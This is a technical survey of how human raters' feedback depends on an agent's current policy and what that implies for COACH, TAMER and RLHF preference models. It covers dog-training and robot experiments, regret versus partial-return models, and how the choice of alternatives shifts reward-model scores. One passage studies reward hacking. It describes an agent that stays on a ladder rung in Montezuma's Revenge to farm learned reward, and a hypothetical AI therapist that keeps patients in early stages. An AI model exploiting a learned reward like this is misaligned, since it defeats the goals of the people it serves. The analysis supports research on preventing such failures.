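One likely reason is that the instructions also gave participants an absolute standard, the fastest safe route, and the detour was slow whichever dog took it. If people combined that standard with a comparison to the dog's habits, the steady dogs would get negative feedback, as they did. Participants may also have been reacting to whether the dog seemed to listen. Someone who had punished the steady dog's detour twice saw it take the same detour again, while the improving dog appeared to have learned from its scoldings.

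A contrast effect would produce much the same results, because a detour may look good after two walks through the green tiles even if a different dog takes it. Fatigue is a less convincing explanation, because every group had watched two short walks before the one used to compare the groups. Researchers could separate contrast from a comparison with the dog's own habits by showing participants two bad walks by one dog and then an alright walk by another dog whose habits they already knew. If people still praised the detour, they would be comparing it with what they had just seen.

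The answer would affect how developers collect feedback. If contrast is responsible, mixing in outputs from other sources could keep a rater's standard steady while the policy improves. If the rater is deliberately judging the agent against its own past behaviour, those outputs shouldn't change her answers much, and developers would have to tell her what standard to use.

### Whether trainers know the current policy

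A trainer can compare an action with the agent's policy only if she has some idea of what that policy is. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a single dog for eight simulated days. The dog moved at random at first and performed perfectly by the sixth day, whatever feedback it received. Participants rated its ability each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true probability that it would choose correctly.

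Participants were much worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The average correlation was 0.44, although *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had reported 0.85 in an earlier analysis of the same experiment. This may not matter much, because the advantage depends on how the agent behaves now, not on how quickly it improved.

A longer version of the experiment, with 41 people, included seven consecutive days of perfect behaviour. Rewards for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day on the scale from −1 to +1, but were still around 0.43 on the twelfth day. If people gave the advantage, a dog that had been perfect for a week would get nothing for another correct step, whereas if they gave a fixed verdict, the rewards would not have fallen at all. Trainers seem to do some of both, although part of the decline may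 be boredom. MacGlashan and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible explanation for similar declines in older studies, which is why they looked for a change in the sign of the feedback as well as its size.

Trainers also differ in what they reward. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their responses to single moves, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for any step that kept it on the path, even one away from the house. Most of the second group had mentioned the house when they described the task, so they probably understood it. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. In that case, their praise depended on the stage of training, which neither a fixed ideal policy nor the advantage captures.

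### How COACH learns from feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), an algorithm for learning from feedback that depends on the agent's current policy. In ordinary actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected. In COACH, the human trainer replaces the critic.

The policy has adjustable parameters θ. Each round of learning has four steps:

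1. The agent picks action a in state s at random, according to the probabilities in its policy.
2. The trainer responds with feedback f.
3. The algorithm works out how to change the parameters to make that action more likely, written ∇π(s, a), and divides by the action's current probability, π(s, a). Without the division, common actions would receive more total adjustment just because they come up more often.
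4. It changes the parameters by Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), where α is a small number called the learning rate.

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. Suppose the agent in the table takes the best action 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. It tries the middle action and receives −2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a standard policy that has one parameter for each action, the middle action's probability falls from 20% to 16%, the best action's rises from 60% to 64%, and the worst action's stays close to 20%.

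This is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the expected return fastest. Sutton and colleagues had shown in 1999 that this direction is

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a),

where ρ is the expected return and d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. An agent that follows its policy takes action a with probability π(s, a), which cancels the division in the fourth step. If the trainer's feedback were Q^π(s, a), the average update would therefore point in exactly this direction.

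Advantage feedback subtracts V^π(s) from every action's score, which subtracts V^π(s) × Σ_a ∇π(s, a) from the inner sum. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so if some rise, others fall by the same total amount. Σ_a ∇π(s, a) is therefore zero, and subtracting V^π(s) leaves the inner sum unchanged.

The same argument works for any number that depends only on the state. A trainer who becomes equally stricter about every action in a situation does not change the average direction of learning, though she may make individual updates noisier. COACH can therefore tolerate the drift in standards described in the previous section when it affects every action in a situation equally. It cannot correct for a trainer who starts to care more about accuracy and less about fluency, because that changes which action is better.

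When a language model's whole response is treated as one action, Q does not depend on the policy. The average update is then the same whether a rater gives a response an absolute score or compares it with the model's usual responses to that prompt, as long as the feedback is on the current policy's responses. The difference matters when a developer stores scores from several policies and trains one reward model on all of them.

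The convergence in COACH's name is to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy could still be better. The result also requires several things of the trainer and the agent:

- The trainer's feedback must match Q or the advantage on average, calculated for the policy the agent has at that moment. She can only estimate that policy by watching.
- The same reward function must lie behind her judgments throughout.
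- The agent must choose its actions at random according to its current policy.

The dog experiments suggest that real trainers meet the first requirement only approximately.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH and TAMER with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes long-term reward. The simulated agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid without stepping on the squares along the direct route. Each algorithm ran 99 times with each of three kinds of computer-generated feedback.

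| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden square | Learned the route | Could fail to learn | Poor at first, reasonable once feedback could also affect earlier actions |
| A fixed verdict on each action | Fell into positive reward cycles | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| The advantage over the current policy | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

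COACH performed best overall. However, the researchers generated feedback to suit each algorithm in turn, so the table shows how much a mismatch between feedback and algorithm can hurt performance, but not which kind of feedback people give.

One version of COACH needed an eligibility trace to handle task rewards. The trace is a running record of recent actions that lets one piece of feedback adjust several of them, with less effect on older ones. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later examined whether COACH with traces still converges to a good policy under three kinds of feedback: the reward for a single step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

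The original COACH can settle on a worse policy under the first two types of feedback because it ignores discounting. In an example from Shah and colleagues, going left earns an agent 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 points now and nothing afterwards. Left is better only if a point on the next step is worth more than 0.6 of a point now, but COACH goes left regardless. For advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues accept the original argument that COACH should converge.

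Their corrected version, E-COACH, reduces the effect of feedback later in an episode and gives each action full credit for everything that follows it. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, to a local optimum or to a saddle point, where learning can stall before it reaches a local optimum. For the match-or-mismatch feedback, the proof also assumes that the algorithm gets close to the best policy for that feedback.

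An algorithm can credit an action with the sum of the feedback on it and on later actions, whether the feedback is rewards or advantages. If it is rewards, the sum is the return, which the agent should maximize. If it is advantages, the later ones average zero because the agent is then following its policy, so the sum is on average the action's own advantage. A trainer therefore doesn't have to tell the algorithm which kind she is giving. But the proofs assume that she gives one kind consistently, and the dog trainers seemed to mix fixed judgments with comparisons to the dog's current behavior.

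In Shah and colleagues' simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Q-learning also did well with advantage feedback, unlike in the earlier comparison. TAMER again had difficulty. How much a mismatch hurts an algorithm's performance therefore depends partly on the task and settings.

### Robots and forgotten lessons

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the co-authors trained it with a game controller, using feedback of +1, +4 and −1. COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Of these, TAMER learned to follow a ball, hide from it, and keep a certain distance from it. TAMER failed to learn the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts, which were travelling back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and driving to the cylinder after first learning to follow the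 ball there.

TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. To show why, the researchers taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They gave many quick rewards for staying, and the algorithm added these into a large score. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed. After the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

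Rewarding the robot for staying led it to move forward instead. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying, so when the robot received a small one, TAMER lowered its estimate until it was below the estimate for moving forward. COACH doesn't compare feedback with a predicted reward, so any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

Ordinary diminishing returns can cause the same problem. Suppose TAMER tries the middle action from the table early on and learns a score of 5. It then tries the best action and learns a score of 10. As the best action becomes a habit, the trainer's praise for it drops to 1 or 2, and TAMER lowers its estimate to match. Once that estimate falls below 5, the agent goes back to the middle action, although the trainer never thought the middle action was better.

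The robot comparison is informative about that mechanism but is weak evidence about which algorithm would suit ordinary users. The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately gave differential and diminishing feedback, which TAMER handles badly. A trainer who praised every correct action equally might have found little difference between the two algorithms.

A trainer's silence can also be misunderstood. COACH treats it as a sign that the policy should stay as it is. But Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Loftin and colleagues in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mostly punished. If a trainer only rewards, silence may be a criticism. Cederborg and colleagues found that they could change what silence meant by telling trainers how the agent would interpret it. A developer can therefore prevent this misunderstanding by explaining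 in the instructions how the algorithm interprets silence.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. The resulting algorithm, Deep COACH, learned from raw images in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than a hundred pieces of feedback. A neural-network version of TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes forgot the task permanently. The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved. This decline fits diminishing returns, but it appeared with both algorithms, and the trainers were again two of the authors.

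To get more out of so little feedback, Deep COACH stores it and uses it repeatedly, including after the policy has changed. It adjusts for the change by weighting each stored action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, much as Ackermann and colleagues do with old comparisons. (The theory behind this correction requires the agent to pick actions at random, but Deep COACH always takes the most likely one so that trainers can see what it has learned.)

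The correction accounts for how often the agent would now take the action, but not for the policy the trainer was comparing it with. Suppose she gave the middle action +1 when the agent usually took the worst one. That +1 is still stored after the agent has learned the best action, although she would now give the middle action −1.

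## Which future behaviour a rater has in mind

When a task takes many steps, raters often judge unfinished work. They may have to compare two half-repaired programs, or two robots that have started tidying a kitchen. Their judgment depends on what they expect to happen next, and therefore on who they think will continue the work.

Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a slow program, and a rater compares recordings of two attempts. Each recording stops after an hour, before the program runs any faster. In the first, the agent has taken the program apart to rebuild it (state 1). In the second, it has started on a simple patch (state 2). A successful rebuild is worth 2, but the current agent would never finish it, so state 1 is worth 0 under its policy. The patch is worth 1 whoever finishes it. If the rater imagines a skilled programmer carrying on, the Bradley-Terry formula gives her a σ(2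 − 1) = 73% chance of preferring the first attempt. If she imagines the current agent carrying on, the chance is σ(0 − 1) = 27%.

If the agent improves until it completes a fraction p of its rebuilds, state 1 is worth 2p, so a rater who imagines the current agent starts to favour the first attempt once p passes one half. At p = 0.9 she prefers it 69% of the time. This is a concept shift, because her label has changed while the recordings and what she wants have stayed the same. A rater who always imagined a skilled programmer would give stable labels, but training on them would lead a weak agent to take apart programs that it can't rebuild.

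### Four models of the answer

A segment is a stretch of behaviour from state s₀ to state s_T, with action a_t and reward r_t at each step. Four models of the rater's choice differ in how they score a segment. All four then apply the logistic function to the difference between two segments' scores, as the Bradley-Terry model does.

- Partial return is the reward collected within the segment, Σ r_t. Most work on RLHF has assumed it.
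- Summed optimal advantage is Σ [Q\*(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)], where the star means that the best possible policy carries on. It is zero if every action was the best available, and negative otherwise. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed this model and call the same quantity with its sign reversed the segment's regret.
- Bootstrapped return is Σ r_t + V(s_T), where V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed this model.
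- Policy-labelled regret, with its sign reversed, is Σ [Q^μ(s_t, a_t) − V\*(s_t)], where μ is the behaviour policy, the one that produced the segment. It comes from Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*.

The last column of the table applies each model to the coding agent. It treats each hour as one action and assumes that both attempts began with the same program, from which the best policy has an expected value of 2.

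| Model | Depends on the rater's beliefs? | Depends on the optimal policy? | Depends on the behaviour policy? | Chance of preferring the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | No | No | 50% |
| Summed optimal advantage | Yes, and assumes they are correct | Yes | No | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return | Yes, right or wrong | Only if she expects it to carry on | Only if she expects it to carry on | 73% or 27% |
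| Policy-labelled regret | Yes, and assumes they are correct | Yes, as the standard | Yes | 27% |

Under policy-labelled regret, the first attempt scores 0 − 2 = −2 and the second 1 − 2 = −1. If a skilled agent had made the first recording, its score would be 2 − 2 = 0 and the preference would return to 73%, even if the recording looked exactly the same. COACH compares with the current policy instead of the best one, which makes no difference for single actions from the same state. In longer segments, each action's score includes the mistakes that μ is likely to make later, so one expected mistake lowers the score of every action before it. It isn't obvious that people count this way.

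### Judging prospects as well as rewards

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably choose the second clip.

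Regret gets this right because it includes the car's prospects. If nothing in the task is left to chance, Q\*(s_t, a_t) equals r_t + V\*(s_{t+1}), and most of the terms in the sum cancel. What remains is

Σ r_t + V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀),

the reward so far plus the change in prospects. Suppose a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first car loses nothing within the clip, but its prospects fall from 0 to −100, so it scores −100. The second starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, so V\*(s₀) is −1. It takes the scrape and ends up safe, for a score of −1 + 0 + 1 = 0.

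Bootstrapped return also ranks the second car higher, but it leaves out the starting position, so it can disagree with regret. For example, one chess player might play perfectly from a lost position while another blunders from a winning position into a drawn one. Regret ranks the first player higher because he made no mistakes, while bootstrapped return ranks the second higher because his position is now better. A rater could reasonably mean either, depending on whether she thinks she is judging the play or the result.

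The models also differ in how they treat luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return and a high bootstrapped return. But it was a bad decision, and the full regret formula penalizes it because Q\* averages over all possible draws. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or screen design can push them towards one or the other.

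To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each ordinary move cost a dollar or two. Coins added a little money and roadblocks took a little away. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

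They measured each model's average penalty on choices it had not been fitted to, using the same log penalty as in reward-model training. Guessing 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which means they typically gave the person's choice a probability of 54% and 57% respectively. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same small amount, people still tended to prefer the drive that had improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

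This is good evidence that people consider prospects, but much weaker evidence for the regret formula itself, because a model that gives people's choices a typical probability of 57% leaves most of their behaviour unexplained. The researchers also designed the grid so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, so many participants cannot have known the true V\*. The study did not vary who would drive the van after the clip ended, so we can't tell from it whether raters imagined perfect driving or driving like their own.

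### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked which model a developer should want raters to follow. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers generated by it always lead to a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best in each state.

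Partial return fails in three situations. One is when raters never make errors and the task involves chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. But in both cases the rater prefers a win to safety and safety to a loss, so her answers can't show which action is better. If she sometimes made errors, their frequency would give a clue to the size of the prize.

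Partial return also fails when a task can end early. For example, a maze might give a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches the exit. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1, so the agent should now avoid the exit forever. But this change adds the same total to any two segments of equal length, so the rater's predicted choices between them stay the same.

The third failure occurs when segments are a single step long. Partial return then doesn't involve the discount factor, so we can't infer from the answers how much the rater cares about later rewards, although this often determines the best policy.

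These proofs assume that the rater's answers follow the model in question. In simulations on 100 random delivery grids, with each model trained on answers generated by that model, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model at every dataset size. With the human answers, both models produced near-optimal policies given enough data, but the regret model needed less. The partial return model did so only after the researchers collected a second batch of pairs chosen to suit it. Without that batch, its policy did worse than moving at random.

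### When the rater is wrong about what comes next

A rater who judges by regret has to know what the best policy would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often build AI systems for tasks where nobody knows this. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. Segment A takes one step to the left and incurs a penalty of 1. Segment B takes two steps and incurs a penalty of 2, but gets the robot closer to the treasure by the ordinary route. Most people would choose B, but someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose A.

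Suppose the grid doesn't wrap, and the learner knows this, but the rater thinks it does. If the learner assumes that her answers follow the true optimal advantage, it explains her preference for moving left by inferring that she attaches a large reward to the left edge. It mistakes her false belief about the grid for a goal. A learner that assumes her answers follow bootstrapped return can instead attribute the error to V, the return she expects from the left edge, and leave her reward for reaching the treasure unchanged.

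Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general, given two axioms:

1. Some reward function r expresses the rater's preferences between complete futures, including gambles among them.
2. The rater has some policy and some account of the environment in mind. She prefers one segment to another exactly when she prefers the future that she imagines following from it.

The second axiom also requires that, in the future the rater imagines, the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. By the alignment theorem, some pair (r, V) then reproduces all her choices between segments through bootstrapped return, and in any such pair, r also expresses her preferences between complete futures. The learner doesn't need to know which policy she imagined or whether she pictured the environment correctly.

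This is possible because V(s_T) is the same for two segments that end in the same state, so it cancels and her choice between them depends only on the rewards. Once the rewards are known, comparisons between segments that end in different states reveal V.

The condition about the long run excludes a rater who thinks that one mistake could ruin everything permanently, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file. Adding fictitious states and actions to the model extends the theorem to some excluded cases, including a rater who ignores the future altogether. A more important limit for a changing policy is that the theorem has only one V. If the rater expects the current policy to continue, and that policy improves during the project, her V changes and no single V fits both her early and late answers. But her r stays the same, so a developer who recorded the date of each label could in principle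 fit one reward function with a separate V for each round.

In a simulation, two artificial raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but only one of them believed that the grid wrapped around. Their choices differed, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when V was large compared with the rewards, and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

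It is also relatively safe for the learner to assume bootstrapped return when the rater follows another model. With unlimited data, the learner still recovers the right reward from a rater who uses partial return, since V can be zero, and from one who uses optimal advantage, provided that she understands the environment. The reverse mistake is worse. If raters use bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, the learned rewards depend on which pairs the developer showed. An action that often appears with a promising ending can then get a higher reward than a better action that appears with a poor one.

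### Mistaking advantage or value for reward

Most RLHF systems assume that raters judge by partial return, however the raters actually judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens if raters judge by regret instead. Training fits a number to each action so that the sums over segments explain the raters' choices. If those choices come from regret, the numbers are optimal advantages, and the developer then gives them to the agent as rewards.

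Treating advantages as rewards does no harm if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and the others have less, so the agent can collect at most 0, which it gets by always taking the best action. The discount factor also stops mattering, and the agent learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because each advantage already accounts for later consequences. This may be why methods based on partial return work so well even though they describe people poorly.

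Learned advantages are never exact, though, and comparisons between segments of equal length can't show whether they are all too high or too low by the same amount. Suppose the best actions around some loop are estimated at +0.1 instead of 0. An agent that treats these estimates as reward can repeat the loop forever, collecting 0.1 at each step. If the estimates are −0.1, it will try to end the task as soon as possible, even if it should keep going.

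Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, with answers generated from regret. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Adding imaginary steps worth nothing after the end of each task moved the best advantages closer to zero but did not completely remove the bias. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest.

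The consequences are worse if the learner mistakes value for reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider raters who compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes partial return and gives each state one reward. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward equals the rater's value function V plus a constant, so the learner treats what is useful for reaching a goal as the goal itself. With longer segments, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

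Even a slight mixture can be enough, as Marklund and colleagues show with an example that has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state, where attempts to move on rarely succeed. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The best policy keeps trying to reach the goal and earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step in learned reward, while continuing to the goal earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however small, this happens if the goal is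 valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

Marklund and colleagues point to a real case in Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a learned reward function in 2018. The avatar has to climb a ladder to get the key, but the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. The reward model had evidently learned to reward progress towards the key, and the agent could collect that reward repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that learns from professional transcripts to reward patients' first short abstentions from compulsive handwashing. A cured patient would leave, so the system might keep inducing short abstentions without ever moving on to longer ones. A developer who noticed this could correct it, though perhaps only until the system started repeating some other intermediate step.

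Exact advantages would not have rewarded the avatar for staying on the top rung. The rung has a high value for as long as the avatar stands on it, but no action, including staying there, has a positive optimal advantage.

### Recording which policy produced each segment

Neither optimal advantage nor bootstrapped return accounts for the policy that produced the segment, unless the rater happens to have that policy in mind. Cho and colleagues argue that leaving it out causes "likelihood mismatch". Suppose the rater of the coding agent sees labelled attempts by two agents. She prefers patches from the weak agent, because its rebuilds go wrong, and rebuilds from the strong agent, because they succeed. If the learner assumes that all the attempts came from the best policy, it treats her preferences as contradictory answers about the same choice and attributes the difference to chance. Recording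 which agent made each attempt would resolve the contradiction.

Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), stores that record and trains the policy directly, without a reward model. It uses a version of reinforcement learning in which the best policy π\* keeps some randomness, and in which the negated regret of an action is

α [log π\*(a | s) − D(s, a)].

Here α sets the amount of randomness, and D sums the expected differences between the behaviour policy and π\* at later steps, with distant steps counting less. Training raises the probability of actions in the preferred segment. It also moves the learned policy towards the policy that produced that segment and away from the one that produced the other. Dropping D gives contrastive preference learning (CPL), an earlier method based on optimal advantage.

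Cho and colleagues tested the methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking an object out of a bin. One dataset was fairly uniform, and the other mixed segments from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks, for the setting where each segment appeared in only one comparison.

| Method | Uses the behaviour policy? | Uniform data | Mixed data |
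|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | Yes | 72% | 66% |
| P-IQL, which learns a reward function first | No | 69% | 58% |
| CPL | No | 51% | 40% |

PPL lost the least from mixing the data, but much of its lead comes from the bin task, where it succeeded 84% of the time on the mixed data, against 48% for P-IQL and 18% for CPL. P-IQL did better than PPL on three of the other tasks, though not always by much. The mixed data also contained more failures, so the drop in each row doesn't measure the effect of mixing alone.

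A separate test gives more direct evidence for recording the policy. The researchers replaced the true policy labels with the assumption that each segment came from a policy certain to take exactly those actions. This made little difference on the uniform data but lowered performance substantially on the mixed data. Old logs rarely record which policy was running, so developers who want this information need to save it from the start.

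No people took part in the experiments; a trained critic (a program that estimates values) labelled the segments by estimated regret. The experiments therefore show how to learn from raters who judge in roughly this way, but they don't show that human raters do. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding model between partial return and regret, in which the rater needs some idea of how the policy under evaluation will continue but doesn't need to know the best possible policy.

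Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who reads half of a solution mentally completes it, so which of two half-solutions she prefers can depend on whether she imagines a good or a bad ending. Their method, RePO, extends the DPO formula with a term for the behaviour policy's later choices.

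They trained a model of four billion parameters on preferences between the answers of four other models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the answers, RePO scored 55% after a correction for length, against 33% for DPO. KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer, scored 52%, and it beat RePO on Arena-Hard by 63.9 to 60.1. On mathematical problems, RePO did about as well with a guess at the behaviour policy as with the actual policy. RePO is therefore competitive, but the results don't show that its performance depends on knowing the behaviour policy. They also don't test the claim about how people read half-solutions, because the training preferences came from AI judges or answer-checking.

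### Complete responses and long tasks

The choice of model matters much less for the most common kind of RLHF, in which a rater compares two complete responses to one prompt. Each response is a single action with nothing after it, so its partial return is r(x, y). Bootstrapped return adds a V of zero. Optimal advantage subtracts the reward of the best possible response, which is the same for both responses and cancels. Policy-labelled regret subtracts the same amount, and the behaviour policy has no later actions where it could make mistakes. All four models therefore predict σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

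*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which is mainly about training raters to follow a chosen model, gives the general condition under which regret and partial return agree, which is that both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this condition to justify comparing whole attempts instead of excerpts, and accepts that a single verdict on a long attempt doesn't show which steps were good.

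A chatbot's response can end before the user's task is done. Suppose a user asks for a travel plan without giving a budget. The chatbot can ask about the budget or guess. Asking is very useful if the chatbot uses the reply well and of little use if it ignores the reply, while guessing is moderately useful either way. As in the coding example, a rater who has seen the chatbot ignore replies may well prefer the guess.

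Developers usually train chatbots to maximize the learned score of each response, as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues (2023) note that this makes little sense if the score is a reward, because it ignores all later turns. If raters judge by regret, the score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The software is the same under both readings, but the regret reading assumes that raters imagine an ideal chatbot continuing the conversation. Training would therefore favour clarifying questions even for a chatbot that can't use the replies.

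The models differ much more when agents work for hours or days. A rater can seldom watch the whole task, so she sees excerpts that begin and end in different situations. Web pages change and other people act, so luck affects the result. The dataset may include work from several versions of the agent, and a newer version or a person may take over a task partway through.

Developers of mathematical reasoning systems already face this problem when they label the steps of a solution automatically. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of an unfinished solution as the probability that its final answer will be correct, and estimates it from sampled continuations. That probability is a state value, so it depends on which model writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the errors that result if a developer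 uses this probability to judge whether a step is correct. A wrong step gets a high score when the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low score when the model makes mistakes afterwards.

A stronger model would presumably correct more wrong steps and fail less often after right ones, so the scores for both would rise as the policy improved. One response is to use two policies. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method by Setlur and colleagues that combines the current policy's chance of success with the progress that a separate reference policy makes from one step to the next. If the developer keeps the reference policy fixed, that part of the score keeps its meaning while the agent changes.

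## Scores that depend on which policy supplied the alternatives

When raters compare complete responses, they don't have to guess what the policy will do next. The scores can still depend on a policy, because a policy wrote the alternatives each response was compared with. The first section showed this with a hasty rater whose answers didn't fit any set of scores. Disagreement between people has the same effect, and can reverse which of two responses scores higher even when nobody makes a mistake or changes an answer.

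### A score reflects an average win rate

Suppose every rater has a fixed ranking of three responses to a prompt, with 55% ranking A over B over C and 45% ranking B over C over A. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B always beats C. Bradley-Terry scores can't reproduce these figures, because B's score would have to be infinitely higher than C's for B to always win.

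The reward model sees the responses but not which group the rater belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's instructions and the day of the week can be hidden context, and so can what she read earlier. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. (A voting rule of the same name ranks candidates in an equivalent way.)

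Their proof assumes that every pair is equally common. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for unequal sampling, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often the developer samples it. The paper also shows that DPO follows the same ordering.

To see why, suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, and a fraction μ(y) of the draws are response y. Let p(x ≻ y) be the fraction of raters who prefer x to y, or one half if x and y are the same. At the scores that minimize the average penalty, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which requires for every response x that

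Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is x's actual average win rate against the sampled responses, and the right side is the average win rate that the scores predict. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives this condition for training that also penalizes large scores, which adds a term proportional to r(x) on the right. With or without this penalty, the right side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so the response with the higher average win rate must get the higher score. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

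The table applies the condition to the three responses, with A and B equally common and C's score set to 0.

| Share of samples that are C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 53% | 65% | 0.99 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 53% | 58% | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 53% | 53% | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 53% | 50% | 1.29 | 1.19 |

A's chance of winning is 5 percentage points higher than B's when the opponent is A or B, but 45 points lower when the opponent is C. A therefore scores higher than B if 0.05 × (1 − μ(C)) is more than 0.45 × μ(C), which is true when C makes up less than 10% of the samples, regardless of how the rest are split between A and B.

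Ordinary training can cross this threshold by itself. Suppose the starting policy writes the three responses equally often, so B scores highest. With a penalty strength of 0.5 for leaving the starting policy, the best new policy writes B 72% of the time, A 25% and C 3%. If the developer then collects new comparisons from this policy and fits the scores again, A scores higher than B. Every rater has the same ranking as before, but the developer might conclude that raters have changed their minds.

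The change in sampling can be very small. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally common types of user, raising one response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two responses. This happens even with unlimited data, so collecting more labels doesn't help.

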